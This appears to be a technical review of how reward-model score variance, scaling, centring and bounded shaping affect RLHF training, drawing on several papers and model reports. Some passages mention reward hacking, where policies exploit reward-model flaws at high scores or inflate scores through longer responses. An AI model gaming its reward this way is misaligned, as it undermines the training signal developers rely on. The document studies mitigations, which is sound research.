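Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores, regardless of the reward model's accuracy. They also show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient,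 so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly.

A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. It shows that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the scores are correctly ordered but nearly equal. Training can also raise the true reward quickly with a reward model that orders nearly every pair wrongly, if that model scores one good response far above the rest.

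#### The experiment with a perfectly accurate reward model

They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and, like Hong and colleagues, used ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback data set. They also built a sixth that ranks responses exactly as ArmoRM does but has low variance. They normalised every reward model to the same overall scale before measuring variance.

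| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

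They then trained the policy with RLOO. The low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, optimizing one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than optimizing ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.40 for accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. Variance and accuracy combined had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

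The less accurate models lost their advantage in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance wasn't enough by itself. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several policies. Training with the highest-variance model increased the scores it assigned the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise accordingly.

#### Uniform and uneven shrinking

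The way Razin and colleagues built their low-variance model suggests that a penalty on score size doesn't necessarily slow the policy down. They multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts and left the rest unchanged. RLOO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the prompts with reduced scores contributed almost nothing to training. GRPO, which does divide by it, would have restored the lost scale on each of those prompts and given practically the same advantages as ArmoRM's original scores.

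Multiplying all the scores by the same number c multiplies the reward variance by c², but Razin and colleagues don't recommend this as a remedy for low variance. When the variance is low, noise from sampling only a few responses can dominate the estimated gradient, and larger scores amplify the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change their main findings. Shrinking all the scores by a constant factor should also do little harm, at least when β is small or normalisation removes the factor.

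A squared-score penalty lies between the two cases. If a policy writes each of two responses half the time, the reward variance is m²/4, where m is the difference between their scores. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts this variance from 8.5 to 3.8 on a one-sided pair, but only from 0.30 to 0.29 on a pair with a 75–25 split. If all the training prompts were like the one-sided pair, the lower bound on training time would rise by about 30% before any normalisation. That effect is modest compared with the thousandfold cut in the experiment, and the penalty reduces variance most on the prompts that have the most to spare.

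Razin and colleagues trained their own reward models with the pair-sum penalty, using TRL's centring option with a coefficient of 0.01. They later subtracted each model's average score over 5,000 responses, and RLOO removed any remaining prompt-specific offsets. The penalty may have changed what the reward models learned, but the centring itself could not have affected the policy's advantages.

They suggest, but do not test, encouraging larger margins during reward-model training as one possible way to raise reward variance. A squared-score penalty does the opposite by discouraging large margins. If the margins grew only because all scores were scaled up by a common factor, GRPO would cancel the increase.

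### The case for bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for limiting the reward. They found that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, sets in mostly at high scores. They also observed that very large rewards make PPO's critic hard to train. The critic minimises squared errors, which quadruple if every reward and prediction doubles, and unstable predictions lead to overly large changes in the policy.

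Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves the reward model as it is and changes the number that the policy receives:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference. With several reference responses, PAR averages the probabilities. Calandriello and colleagues describe an earlier objective, identity policy optimisation, that also rewards a policy for its probability of winning against fixed responses, so PAR can be read as a version of it that gets the probabilities from a reward model.

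The reward always lies between 0 and 1, even for a response with a score of 1,000. No penalty in reward-model training can guarantee such a bound. But a bounded reward doesn't by itself keep the policy close to its starting point. Two rewards can differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy can multiply the odds of one response over another by up to e^(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

#### Centring before the curve

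The offset matters again with PAR because its logistic curve is steepest at zero, where the slope is 0.25, and nearly flat far from it. At the start of training, the policy resembles the model that wrote the reference responses, so r − r_ref is usually near zero and small improvements noticeably raise the reward. If a developer applied the curve to raw scores near 10, the slope would be about 0.00005, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

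Fu and colleagues compared centred and uncentred versions of several such curves, and the centred versions consistently had higher win rates. A pair-sum penalty would partly centre the scores in the same way. Subtracting a reference score removes the prompt's offset exactly, but it requires scoring one more response per prompt. One reference was enough for good results.

#### The comparison with the squared-score penalty

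The experiment trained a two-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared PAR with other remedies, including the squared-score penalty from Safe RLHF. The table gives results after one pass through the data. For the win rates, an AI judge compared each trained policy with the policy before reinforcement learning, and the rates are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test that a judge marks out of ten.

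| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Squared-score penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| Scores standardised with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Scores clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Scores rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
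| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a squared-score penalty prevents overoptimisation, and it counts against the penalty, because the policy trained with the penalised reward model collapsed as completely as the one trained on raw scores. However, raw scores ruined the policy within one pass, so the test was too severe to show a small benefit. The result doesn't rule out a benefit in gentler training.

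The equivalence between scale and β may explain part of the pattern. In another of their experiments, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate. This is equivalent to dividing every score by ten. Reducing a one-sided margin from 5.83 to 3.91 divides it by only about 1.5, so a squared-score penalty should have a much smaller effect.

The same reasoning complicates the case for PAR. At a centred score of zero, PAR's slope is 0.25, which has the same effect on small changes as quadrupling β. At a score of 3, the effect is the same as multiplying β by 22. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also divides the scores by their range, which can be large. If all runs used the same β, some of the advantage of these two methods could come from a stronger effective KL penalty rather than from bounding the scores. A fair test would tune β separately for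 each method.

Clipping failed even though it limits every reward at any given moment. Its limits move with the running mean, so they rise as the policy's scores rise.

PAR's benefit was smaller under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR works partly by stabilising the critic, since GRPO has no critic. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the effect of an extreme score.

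Their findings conflict less with those of Razin and colleagues than they seem to. Razin and colleagues' bound concerns the starting policy's reward variance, and their less accurate reward models did well early in training but badly later. PAR gives its strongest signal at the start and weakens it as the policy improves. It is designed to slow learning later, when higher scores are least likely to mean better responses.

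### Shaping with a small and a large reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that whether reward shaping helps may depend on the quality of the reward model. In early experiments with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, training kept collapsing. The developers tried two changes in turn, both with a small KL penalty in place. The first was to average the loss within each response and then across responses, instead of equally over all tokens in the batch, so that long responses no longer counted for more. The second was reward shaping, which standardised the scores within each group and then applied the tanh function to keep every reward between −1 and 1.

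| Training | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Loss averaged by response | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Loss averaged by response, with shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The two changes together extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps, and shaping accounts for 400 of the additional 600. The benefit to the policy is less clear. Shaping raised the score on ArenaHard, which tests open-ended responses to difficult prompts, by about two points. But the style-controlled ArenaHard score, which corrects for features such as length, fell by 0.8, and the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by two. Some of the extra training may have improved the style of the responses.

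Since GRPO already removes scale, shaping could help only by changing the relative sizes of the scores within a group. For scores of 0, 1, 2 and 9, the tanh reduces the top response's standardised reward from 1.70 to 0.94. If GRPO then applies its usual normalisation, that response's advantage goes back up to 1.69. The change is small for a group of four with one outlier, so it isn't obvious why shaping extended training by so much.

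With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the developers got slightly better results without the three techniques. The policy scored 91.04 on ArenaHard and 75.03 on AIME 2025 with no KL penalty, no reward shaping and the loss averaged over tokens, compared with 90.03 and 73.80 with all three. The developers recommend using the techniques only when training shows signs of instability.

This comparison used a different policy from the experiment with the small reward model, so the reward model's size may not be the only reason for the contrast. A separate experiment with a single policy supports the developers' explanation. With the small reward model, scores tended to rise through longer responses, whereas response lengths stayed much steadier with the large one. A reward model with fewer exploitable errors has less need for a limit on its scores.

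### When zero itself matters

Subtracting a baseline makes the offset irrelevant only if nothing earlier in training depends on it. Safe RLHF does depend on it, because its cost model scores harm, with zero as the border between harmful and harmless. It maximises the helpfulness score while requiring the average cost to stay below a threshold, which was 0 in the first of the three rounds and −3 in the other two.

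A threshold of zero applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it while still producing many harmful responses. Suppose that harmful responses get a cost of 3.4 and harmless ones get −3.4, which are the best costs for a mixed pair at the recipe's coefficient of 0.01. The average then stays below zero as long as fewer than half of the responses are harmful. To get the average below −3, the policy has to keep harmful responses under 6%.

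These figures depend on the scale of the costs and their zero point. With a squared-score penalty of 0.1, the best costs for the same pair would be about ±1.76, and a policy that wrote only typical harmless responses would still miss the threshold of −3. When the policy misses the threshold, the training code increases the weight on cost relative to helpfulness. If the threshold is out of reach, that weight keeps growing until helpfulness hardly counts. Developers who change the penalty on a cost model therefore need to choose the threshold again. They would also need to do so after adding a constant to every cost, since adding 1 turns an average of −3 into −2.

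The other example involves an ordinary reward model, whose zero has no such meaning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter language model. In the last stage, the team used GRPO with a public reward model and a length penalty. The penalty lowers the score of an overlong response if the raw score is positive but leaves negative scores unchanged.

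Without a length penalty, adding 10 to every score would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. With the penalty, adding 10 would cause more overlong responses to lose points, and subtracting 10 would exempt many of them. How strictly the recipe discourages length therefore depends partly on the overall level of scores that the reward model's training happened to produce.

The accident can be large. Chang and colleagues scored existing responses from three public data sets:

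| Data set | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 |

They warn that Bradley-Terry scores have no shared zero across data sets, so the three can't be ranked from the table. They trained the policy on the prompts from HH-RLHF, where even the preferred responses score below zero on average. An overlong response with a similarly negative score would receive no length penalty. The policy's own responses may well score higher, because the policy is a much stronger model than those that generated the data.

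This stage raised the policy's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%, so it evidently worked despite the arbitrary zero. Centring the scores would have made the rule easier to interpret. Moving the average of the HH-RLHF pairs to zero would put the preferred responses at about 2.1 and the rejected ones at about −2.1, and the length penalty would apply mainly to responses better than the typical one in the data.
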